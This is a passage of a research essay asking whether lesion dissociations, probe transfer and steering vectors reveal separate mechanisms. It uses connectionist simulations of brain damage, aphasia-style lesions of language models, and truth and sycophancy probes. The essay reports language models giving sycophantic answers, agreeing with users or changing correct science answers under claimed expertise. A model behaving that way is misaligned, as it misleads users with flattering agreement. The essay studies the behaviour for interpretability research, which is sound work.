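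They illustrate the difference with a cannonball. Its maximum height, time in the air and distance traveled depend on two parameters, such as its initial speed and angle. One observer might call its flight a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another might count two processes, one that sets the speed and one that sets the direction. A third might also count two, but divide the flight into horizontal and vertical motion. All three agree on the physics. Dunn and colleagues likewise think no statistical method can count systems, because "system" has no agreed definition.

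For sycophancy, a state-trace plot could show that steering changed at least two variables that affect behavior. That would support a modest version of the claim about independent subspaces. It wouldn't show that the model uses different attention heads or algorithms for different subtypes.

The exception for horizontal and vertical stretches is hard to apply to the main test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, in which one vector changed sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed almost flat, and another did the reverse. Ashby and Bamber say that a truly flat stretch would be incompatible with a single system, but that it would take a very large sample to tell one from a slight slope. The dial example has such slopes, since genuine agreement rises only from 99.3% to 99.97% while sycophantic agreement rises by 11 points. Dunn and colleagues go further and give no weight to a dissociation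 that depends on a missing effect, because one variable would explain the data if that effect were slightly positive but not if it were slightly negative.

### Do many weak dissociations add up?

The same dispute bears on whether many ambiguous results together can support a conclusion. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes reanalyzed 63 studies that others had used to argue that people learn categories through two systems, one for simple rules and one for categories that require combining several features. They found that most of the studies were consistent with a single curve and concluded that the evidence for two systems was much more limited than it had seemed.

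In reply, *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* (Ashby, 2019) compared the studies to coin tosses. One head is weak evidence that a coin is biased, but 63 heads in a row are strong evidence. Stephens and colleagues answered in *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* that they had never regarded the method as the final arbiter between theories, only as an improvement on earlier methods. Dunn and colleagues had already argued that even a hundred dissociations provide no support for several systems if each is consistent with a single curve.

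Davies's likelihood ratio implies that results accumulate as evidence for a theory only if each is more probable under that theory than under its rival. Ashby has a good case that the results on category learning meet this condition, because the two-system theory had predicted in advance which kind of learning each manipulation would harm more. For example, it predicted that delayed feedback would do more harm to learning that combines features, and that a distracting memory task would do more harm to learning rules. The rival single-system model made no such predictions, so each success favored the two-system theory a little, even if the data also fitted one curve.

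Vennemeyer and colleagues' replications in other models don't accumulate in this way, at least for the two kinds of agreement. They repeated the steering test in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same filtered questions, the same starting limits and the same directions of steering. Under these conditions, the results would be selective in every one of those models even if a single dial controlled both kinds of agreement, so repeating the test adds almost no evidence against a single dial. Steering in both directions from intermediate rates of agreement would be more informative, even in just one model.

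## Can a network without separate modules show double dissociations?

A network without separate modules can show double dissociations in more than one way. Researchers who simulate brain damage build the network themselves, so they can check whether a double dissociation leads to the right conclusion about its parts. Most of these networks are far smaller than a language model. Input units pass activation through weighted connections to a layer of hidden units, which pass it on to output units. Training adjusts the weights, and a lesion removes some of the units or connections.

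### Abstract and concrete words

After brain damage, some people misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "ocean" for "river". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, used networks to study this disorder. Nearly all such patients read concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract ones, such as "justice". The patient PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones. The only known exception was CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones correctly. By the traditional argument, these opposite patterns suggest separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

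David Plaut reproduced both patterns in one network in 1995. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with 10 hidden units at each step between them. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged activation with the meaning units and moved a roughly correct pattern toward the nearest learned meaning. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

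No part of the network was reserved for either kind of word. The difference arose because Plaut and Shallice, following earlier theories, gave the meanings of concrete words more features than those of abstract ones. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words therefore made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on the direct ones. When a word has many features, the active ones can help the clean-up units restore those that are missing.

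To see how this produces a double dissociation, take an invented example in which the network can read a word if the direct connections and the clean-up units together give its meaning a total support of at least 0.7.

| | Concrete word | Abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| 40% of direct support lost | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64 |
| 80% of clean-up support lost | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 |

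Damage to the direct connections makes only the abstract word unreadable, and damage to the clean-up units makes only the concrete word unreadable. Both words use both the connections and the units, just as both tasks used both modules in Davies's system, yet the dissociation isn't a resource artifact.

The same could happen with sycophancy. Suppose a language model's reply to pushback depends on some attention heads that supply relevant knowledge and others that track what the user wants to hear. The model uses both sets in disputes about facts and in disputes about opinions, but knowledge matters more for facts and the user's wishes matter more for opinions. Ablating the knowledge heads would then affect replies about facts more, and ablating the other heads would affect replies about opinions more.

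### Does the effect survive in larger networks?

Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached a more conservative conclusion in 1995. In one of their tasks, a network had to copy eight binary digits, but flip the last three whenever the first four were all 0 or all 1. The copying rule covered 224 of the 256 possible inputs, and the exception covered the other 32. In small networks, some lesions harmed the rule more and others harmed the exception more. As the networks grew, these double dissociations turned into single ones, in which lesions always harmed the exception more. The pattern was much the same whether Bullinaria and Chater removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise to the weights.

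Damage impairs the exception more because regular words reinforce one another during training. Bullinaria gives the example of a network that reads words aloud. Training it on "dint" improves its reading of "tint", because both words require the same weight changes. Training it on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" worse, and training it on "comb" has little effect. After training, the network is further from misreading regular words, so it takes more damage to make it get them wrong.

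Small networks can break this pattern because a single hidden unit may matter too much. To check for this, Bullinaria calculates how much each hidden unit j contributes to the total input of an output unit i:

C = w_ij a_j / Σ_k w_ik a_k,

where a_j is the hidden unit's activation and w_ij is the weight of its connection to the output unit. If C is far below 1 for every hidden unit, losing one of them hardly changes the output. But contributions can be negative, so a single contribution can exceed the total. If three hidden units contribute +5, −4 and +1, the total is +2, and C is 2.5 for the unit that contributes +5. Without that unit the total is −3, and the output flips.

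Ratios above 1 were common in Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden units and rare in the one with 100. Avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Bullinaria thinks two early simulations, from 1978 and 1988, produced double dissociations only because they were so small that individual units acted as modules.

Language models are much larger, but they don't necessarily spread every computation widely. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that researchers can remove most attention heads with little loss, while damage to a few critical neurons can reduce a model's output to repetitive noise. Researchers could look for unusually influential heads before interpreting an ablation. All heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so a version of Bullinaria's ratio is easy to compute along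 any chosen direction.

### Frequency and training

In a 1993 simulation, Marchman trained a network with 45 hidden units to produce English past tenses and found that damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The irregular verbs had appeared in training up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. Bullinaria argues that this difference explains the result, since frequent items are also more resistant to damage. In Bullinaria's own network, making the irregular items 20 times as frequent reversed the usual pattern too.

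Balancing the two effects can produce a double dissociation even in a large, fully distributed network. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavier damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so at carefully chosen severities the two kinds of damage gave opposite results. The case is contrived, but Bullinaria points out that languages tend to lose irregular words or make them regular unless they are common, so real vocabularies may have a similar balance.

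Baez and colleagues controlled for the length and wording of their conversations, but it is much harder to control for how often a model encountered disputes about facts and disputes about opinions during training. If one kind was much more common, the model's behavior in that kind of dispute might resist damage better for that reason alone.

McClelland and Lupyan produced opposite deficits by interfering with how a network learned. They trained one network to produce both regular and irregular past tenses, then repeated the training with two different changes. In one case, they removed 80% of the connections at the start. In the other, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending in 60% of the examples, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the "d" in "loved".

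| Training | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| Sparse connections | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often hidden | 38% | 97% |

They concede that a real hearing problem would probably affect irregular verbs too, so the contrast would be less extreme. Still, two language models with the same architecture could likewise show opposite weaknesses because they were trained on different data, even if neither had separate systems for the two behaviors.

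### Picking the extreme cases

All of these dissociations have an identifiable cause, but dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They then lesioned it in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of its connections.

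The lesions were equally severe, but their effects varied widely. On each type of word, the scores formed a skewed bell curve, with moderate impairment the most common result. Scores on different types were only partly correlated. Some lesions spared irregular nouns and badly impaired regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Comparing one network from each extreme would show a double dissociation, even though the two had the same design, training and amount of damage. Some lesions even raised a score above its original level, which losing a resource should never do.

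Part of this variation comes from the small number of irregular nouns. The network knew only 20 of them before the damage, so losing one lowered its score by 5 percentage points. If the lesions destroyed words independently, those scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. For the regular verbs, of which the network knew about 800, the standard deviation would be less than 2 points, yet Juola and Plunkett found anything from little to severe impairment. Their lesions must therefore have affected many regular verbs together. Some connections may have been especially important for those verbs, but Juola and Plunkett did not examine this possibility. The experiment shows that opposite deficits don't require separate modules, but it doesn't rule out some specialization.

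Juola and Plunkett compare the situation to that of a neurologist in an emergency ward. Most patients with head injuries have an uninteresting mixture of symptoms, and only the few unusual ones end up in journals. CAV, the only known patient of that kind, could be one of these cases.

Researchers who search a language model for selective components have the same problem. Suppose someone ablates each of the 272 attention heads in Gemma-3-4B and measures how much more each ablation affects factual sycophancy than opinion sycophancy. If the differences follow a bell curve, the most extreme head on each side will typically be almost three standard deviations from the average, even if no head is specialized. The researcher should therefore report the whole distribution and test the chosen heads on new conversations, where a head that looked selective because of a few particular prompts will probably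 no longer look selective.

Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, found similar scatter in a simplified version of Plaut's network, and Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) published the full results. The network had no hidden units. One set of connections ran from letters to meanings, and another joined the meaning units to one another. They trained ten versions of the network on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections in each copy.

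Damage between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 networks had more trouble with concrete words. Damage among the meaning units produced only concrete deficits. Malharin and colleagues add that damage at either site in Plaut's original network could produce either deficit, although each site usually produced one of the two.

Their test was easy to pass, however, because they set no minimum for how much worse a network had to be on one kind of word. With 100 random lesions, a few small reversals are not surprising. They also measured error as the distance between the pattern a network produced and the correct one, which is an awkward way to compare words with different numbers of features. If a network lost a meaning altogether, the distance would be greater for a concrete word, because it has more features to lose. This may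 explain some of the concrete deficits. It can't explain why damage between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, so the two sets of connections probably contribute differently to the two kinds of word.

### Specialized units

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, looked inside their networks to see whether double dissociations reflected specialization. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task, then removed one hidden unit at a time. In an average network, about five removals harmed performance on the exception more than on the rule, about four harmed the rule more, and the rest harmed both about equally or had no effect.

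In the network they describe in detail, the units specialized during training. Ten of them each encoded a single input digit, and removing nine of these harmed the rule more than the exception. Three encoded the patterns that triggered the exception, and removing any of them harmed the exception more. The last three had no interpretable role, and removing them had little effect.

In a second task, networks with only nine hidden units judged logical arguments. Removing one unit from one of these networks caused 192 errors on "if … then" arguments and none on the others. Removing another caused 192 errors on "not both … and" arguments and none on the others. This is a very clean double dissociation, yet the unit whose removal affected only "if … then" arguments also responded to "not both … and" arguments. A researcher who saw only the errors could easily have concluded that each unit handled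 one type of argument, and would have missed half of what this unit encoded.

Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation in a network requires some specialization, but that the pattern of errors doesn't reveal exactly what each part does. The first conclusion is harder to accept because their networks were small enough for single units to act as modules, a risk Bullinaria warned about, and they didn't test larger ones. Bullinaria's balance of frequency and regularity also suggests that specialization isn't always necessary.

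### The dispute over modules

Bullinaria sees no real conflict between Plaut's double dissociation and the finding that double dissociations disappear in large distributed networks. Plaut damaged two places that contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so we should expect opposite effects. Bullinaria thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call those places modules, and would prefer to avoid the word. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere, while the psychologist Max Coltheart defined it without requiring any of these properties.

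If a module is a component that can be damaged independently of others, Plaut's direct connections and clean-up units both qualify. But neuropsychologists had inferred more specific modules from patients like CAV and PW, one for abstract words and another for concrete words, and Plaut's network contains neither. McClelland and Lupyan object to this inference from categories defined by experimenters to modules specialized for those categories. The same inference matters for sycophancy, since "factual" and "opinion" are researchers' categories.

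The simulations therefore show that a double dissociation doesn't guarantee a separate module for each task, but double dissociations can still be informative. In Plaut's network, lesions at the two sites had different effects on average, which correctly suggests that the sites had different roles. Drawing that inference requires many lesions at each site, because a single pair of lesions could come from the extremes of one distribution.

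Simulations can also make a dissociation more informative by showing which results a type of network fails to produce. Bullinaria describes a patient, KT, who read every regular word and made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Networks with a single route from print to sound show this pattern when damaged. They have not reproduced the pattern of another patient, WB, who read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Chater counts this kind of deficit as a challenge for some of these models.

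### Lesions in language models

More recently, several research groups have compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Speech in Broca's aphasia is typically halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The two have long been a textbook example of a double dissociation.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, asked whether a model with more separate parts would show clearer dissociations. They compared OLMo, an ordinary or "dense" model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small networks called experts in place of a single MLP, and a router sends each token to eight of them. They trained copies of both models on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia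 and ranked every component by how much it contributed to learning each type. They then damaged the highest-ranked components in the original models, up to 2% of the total.

These lesions did more harm than random lesions of the same size. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up reducing performance by similar amounts. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions, and the gap widened as the damage increased. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixture-of-experts model has more separable language functions.

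But their main measure combines fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming into a single score. A lower score shows that one lesion did more harm overall, which could happen in a system with no specialization. To show a dissociation, they would need to report at least two of those abilities separately and find that the lesions affected them differently. Their sample replies suggest such a difference, but they all come from one prompt, "How are you today?" The comparison between the models is also uneven, because an expert is a whole small network, while the components damaged in the dense model were individual MLP dimensions.

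Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) measured symptoms separately in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged attention or MLP weights at different layers of five models with about a billion parameters each, and had another model check more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to either kind of component caused at least one symptom in a little under 60% of outputs, but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word sounds. The difference held across models and prompts, and after matching for the total number of symptoms, but it was small. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, rising to 8.1 when the researchers removed a component's weights completely.

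This is fairly good evidence of specialization, but along different lines from human aphasia. Damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of human samples, and their meaning was unclear in 14%, compared with 45%. Human experts labeled a subset, in which 50 of the 306 human samples and none of the 255 model samples fitted a classical type of aphasia. Larger models were also harder to disrupt. In a model with seven billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. If a large model shows no dissociation, the lesion may therefore just have been too small.

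Scoring models against human patients can also introduce the dissociation researchers are looking for. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) used language models' errors to predict where a human patient with similar errors would have brain damage. The predictions linked errors of meaning and errors of sound to different brain pathways. But the prediction system had learned from patients in whom the two kinds of error were already associated with different pathways. As the paper acknowledges, the apparent dissociation may come from the patients' data and reveal nothing about how language models are organized.

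*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched eleven models for attention heads whose removal would produce a particular type of aphasia. The models had to retell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and a classifier trained largely on patients' transcripts scored their responses. The researchers removed heads one after another until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5, then restored every head they could without losing the effect. They found a lesion for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia in 32 of 44 attempts.

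These successes don't establish that the two types have separate circuits. The two lesions in the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and overall they shared about three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made a story more Broca-like, it usually made the story more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. On other prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language but produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The researchers had searched for heads whose removal produced the intended type in one answer, and picking extreme cases this way risks finding effects that rarely recur.

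Steering vectors did much better on new prompts. The researchers built one vector for each type from the difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. Two experts labeled the answers, and the table counts an answer as a given type if either expert labeled it that way.

| Vector | Labeled Broca-like | Labeled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

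This pattern resembles a double dissociation, although the columns aren't independent measures of two symptoms because each expert could give an answer only one label. The vectors were also similar, with median cosine similarities between 0.79 and 0.90. They shared mostly a general shift toward aphasic speech, and a small remaining part of each vector distinguished the types. In the earlier three-entry example, nearly orthogonal vectors had the same effect on behavior. Here, similar vectors have different effects, so high cosine similarity can't establish that two behaviors share a mechanism either.

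## Can probes and steering vectors fail to transfer when the mechanism is shared?

As the three-entry example showed, a probe can fail to transfer between two subtypes even if one internal signal drives both, because training makes the probe rely on whatever best separates its training examples. With a little more algebra, the same kind of model also predicts how much transfer should drop, which direction of transfer should drop more, and what effect steering should have.

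### A shared signal and two surface cues

Suppose sycophantic replies have average activations μ and non-sycophantic replies have −μ. Each entry varies independently around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A probe w then scores a random sycophantic reply higher than a random non-sycophantic one by 2 w·μ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of √2 |w|. The chance that the difference is positive is

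AUC = Φ(√2 w·μ / |w|),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best probe for a subtype points along that subtype's μ.

Let subtype A have μ = (0.5, 1, 0) and subtype B have μ = (0.5, 0, 1). The first entry is a signal both subtypes share, and each of the other two is a surface cue that accompanies only one subtype.

| Probe | AUC on A | AUC on B |
|---|---|---|
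| Trained on A | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Trained on B | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Trained on both | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| First entry only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probes trained on A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.2. These numbers are close to those for Llama's sycophancy probes, which scored above 0.90 in-domain and 0.61 and 0.70 on transfer. A's cue is twice as strong as the shared signal, so a probe trained on A does best there by giving the cue twice the weight. A probe that used only the shared signal would transfer without loss, but training on A alone won't produce it, because it scores 0.18 lower on A.

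In the three-entry example, steering still transfers fully if later layers respond only to the first entry, because both difference-in-means vectors raise that entry equally. If steering transfers but a probe doesn't, this therefore suggests that the probe failed because it relied on surface cues.

Llama doesn't fit the simplest version. In the toy model, a small steering effect is roughly the vector's component along the shared signal multiplied by the subtype's sensitivity to that signal. The ratio between the effects on facts and on opinions should therefore be the same for both vectors. In Llama it was 22 to 19 for the factual vector (1.2) and 11 to 59 for the opinion vector (0.2). A single variable could still produce these effects if the response curves bend sharply, as in the "one dial" example, but a partly shared mechanism is a less contrived explanation. If factual sycophancy depended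 on the first and second entries, and opinion sycophancy on the first and third, each vector would affect both subtypes but have a larger effect on its own.

In Gemma, the factual vector moved the factual rate by 68 points, and the opinion vector moved it by 64. The opinion rate moved by 80 points with its own vector and 82 with the factual one. The simplest version of the shared-mechanism explanation predicts that both vectors will work about equally well. But Gemma's probes also transferred well, so there was little transfer failure that surface cues could explain.

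### Why transfer can work in one direction only

Now let A have μ = (0.5, 0) and B have μ = (0.5, 2). The shared signal is equally strong in both, but B also has a strong surface cue.

| Probe | AUC on A | AUC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trained on B | 0.57 | 0.998 |

Along the rows, transfer is one-way. A's probe scores no lower on B than on A, while B's probe falls nearly to chance on A. B adds only a cue that causes nothing, but a researcher might conclude from these scores that B's mechanism contains A's and adds something to it. Down the columns, transfer fails about equally in both directions. A's probe scores 0.24 lower on B than B's own probe does, and B's probe scores 0.19 lower on A than A's own.

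Neuroscientists had met the same problem in brain scans. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes a method in which researchers train a classifier on brain activity from one context and test it on another. Success suggests that a brain region represents something in a form shared by both contexts. Several such studies found that transfer worked better in one direction than the other, and some proposed a neural explanation. In one study, a classifier trained to identify numbers from scans of people looking at digits also worked on scans of people looking at groups of dots, but a classifier trained on the dot scans did not work on the digit scans. The researchers took this to support a theory that only some of the neurons selective for numbers of dots also become selective for digits.

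Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that noise alone can produce such an asymmetry. They simulated a brain region of 900 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. Of these, 392 responded to two conditions, half twice as strongly to the first and half twice as strongly to the second. Two datasets had the same response pattern but different amounts of noise. Training a classifier on the noisier dataset and testing it on the cleaner one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the noisier dataset's signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 and the cleaner one's was above 0.4.

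They attribute this asymmetry to how classifiers place their boundaries, since a few examples can determine the boundary in clean data. But it also appeared with linear discriminant analysis, which uses every example. A simpler explanation is that clean data are easier to classify. Even a rough boundary gets most clean examples right, while the best possible boundary still misclassifies many noisy ones.

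Containment can produce the same result. When the informative voxels in one simulated dataset were a small subset of those in the other, transfer from the smaller set to the larger was better even with equal noise. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck therefore accept containment as an explanation only if the two datasets are about equally noisy. They advise researchers to report transfer in both directions and to use the better one to judge whether anything is shared. This is a reasonable way to detect overlap, but researchers can learn little from it about how much the two conditions don't share.

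*Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from recordings of electrical brain activity. Classifiers trained on other populations did well on one population, but classifiers trained on that population did less well on the others. Another population showed the reverse. The paper treats these patterns as signs of stable structure in the disease's biomarkers, but differences in signal strength and recording conditions could also produce them.

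In the toy model, transfer from A to B depends on μ_A·μ_B / |μ_A|, and transfer from B to A depends on μ_A·μ_B / |μ_B|. The numerators are equal, so the probe from the subtype with the lower in-domain AUC should always transfer better. The sycophancy results of Baez and colleagues don't follow this rule. In Gemma, the opinion probe has the lower in-domain score, but the factual probe transfers better. In Llama, the in-domain scores differ by only 0.01, but the transfer scores differ by 0.09. Signal strength alone therefore doesn't explain either asymmetry, though noise that differs between entries or between subtypes might.

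### Truth probes across tasks

Researchers have also used transfer tests to ask whether models represent truth in one way or several. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers in four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and movie reviews. Most transferred probes scored above chance, but a simple confidence measure based on the model's scores for its own output tokens usually did about as well. Probes beat that measure mainly when transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

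If a model has a general internal signal of whether an answer is right, that signal could well affect its output probabilities. Subtracting the confidence score may therefore remove the signal the probe was meant to detect. A probe and an output score that perform equally well may both depend on it.

Orgad and colleagues did not explain one asymmetry in their results, that probes generalized from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to mathematics. Signal strength may explain it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of their models, the in-domain AUC was 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics, so the probes transferred from the task with the weaker signal to the one with the stronger signal, as the toy model predicts.

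Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets and found that most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, since random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activations of their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

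They also trained sparse probes, which use as few entries as possible, and most pairs shared less than 15% of their entries. But two sparse probes can use different entries to detect the same signal. When several entries carry the same information, sparse training tends to keep only a few of them, and small differences between datasets can decide which.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give the clearest example of a misleading cue. They trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect in-domain but had an AUC near 0 on the negated statements, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind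 of probe transferred well.

An AUC near 0 means that a probe's output is highly informative but its relation to truth has reversed. The early probes may have detected only whether the city and the country belong together. That would explain the reversal, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false.

To see how this changes with depth, let s be the strength of a general truth signal and p the strength of the matching cue. Plain statements then have μ = (s, p) and negated ones μ = (s, −p), so the transferred probe's AUC is

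Φ(√2 (s² − p²) / √(s² + p²)).

The transfer score is below 0.5 when the cue is stronger, exactly 0.5 when the two are equal, and above 0.5 when the truth signal is stronger. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each kind of direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 0.38 and the general one 0.1. By layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. This fits the change from inverted to good transfer and does not require separate mechanisms for plain and negated statements.

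Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before the same factual statements, probes trained with the question were almost orthogonal to those trained without it in the early and middle layers. The question may make the model process the statement differently, so this doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same. But it shows that a probe's direction is sensitive to details such as the prompt, which researchers rarely have in mind when they write about separate mechanisms.

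One of the transfer failures that Poulis and colleagues report is a better candidate for a real difference in algorithm. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. The model can handle two cities by comparing two facts, without counting, but it probably has to keep a count for five. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the five-city statements are also longer, so they can't rule out surface features as the cause.

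### What a good combined probe shows

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call the inference from failed transfer "flawed". A probe may fail to generalize because its training didn't find a general direction that the model does have. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes transferred well between the five but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

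A theorem from machine learning helps to interpret such results. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied when a classifier trained on one source of data, S, will work on a target, T. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they proved that every classifier h of a given type satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence d measures how differently the two sets of inputs are distributed. It is twice the largest gap between how often two classifiers disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

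If a probe does well on its own subtype and badly on the other, then d or λ must be large. If a probe trained on both subtypes does well on both, then λ is fairly small, so much of the failure must come from the difference between the inputs. In that case, a rule that works for both subtypes exists, but training on one subtype didn't produce it.

We can't use the bound to predict when this will happen. Baez and colleagues could tell factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly in both models, which puts d close to 2. Half of d is therefore close to 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. It is consistent with both good transfer in Gemma and poor transfer in Llama.

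A small λ also does not show that the subtypes share a signal. It requires only that a single rule classify both subtypes correctly, and a probe that adds two unrelated cues together can do that, as the discussion of Llama's combined probe showed.

Real combined probes may work in much the same way. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as confirmation that the separate probes are roughly orthogonal, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere with one another when added. But adding identical probes gives a longer copy of the same probe, with no interference. In the first toy model, the best combined probe is exactly the sum of the two separate ones, even though they share a signal. The result shows that a combined probe can be a sum of separate parts, but not whether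 those parts overlap.

A stricter test is to train on several tasks and try the probe on one it has not seen. Azizian and colleagues did this with six training tasks and found substantial losses on the seventh. This doesn't exclude a shared signal either. Extend the first toy model so that each task has the same shared signal of 0.5 and its own cue of 1:

| Number of training tasks | AUC on a new task |
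|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.76 |

Training on more tasks gives each cue less weight relative to the shared signal. Six tasks are too few to remove the cues' influence, and a probe trained on the new task itself would reach an AUC of 0.94. Without a shared signal, the AUC on a new task would stay at 0.50 however many training tasks the researchers used. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Better transfer from adding datasets is stronger evidence of something shared than a combined probe's success on its own training tasks.

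Ying and colleagues also found a measure of similarity that predicts transfer much better than ordinary cosine similarity. For two probes w_A and w_B, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If the test subtype's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe that scores the examples similarly must also do well. The measure is therefore a useful correction to cosine similarity, which gives equal weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. But it can't show whether two probes agree because of a shared cause or a shared cue.

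To separate general from specific directions, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. The first five directions they found this way all worked across the datasets. After removing these and others that worked for groups of datasets, they could still train probes that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the rest. Specific directions therefore coexist with general ones that classify many kinds of truth, and which kind a researcher finds depends on the training data.

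Ying and colleagues' steering results count against the simplest toy model, in which the general direction should steer best. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along both kinds of direction and measured its log-odds of preferring correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model does.

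These effects are small, since 0.05 is a change of about 5% in the odds. The test also used only factual questions, but the general direction came partly from sycophantic lies. Steering along the direction specific to those lies did even more harm than steering along the general one, so including those lies may explain the general direction's poor result.

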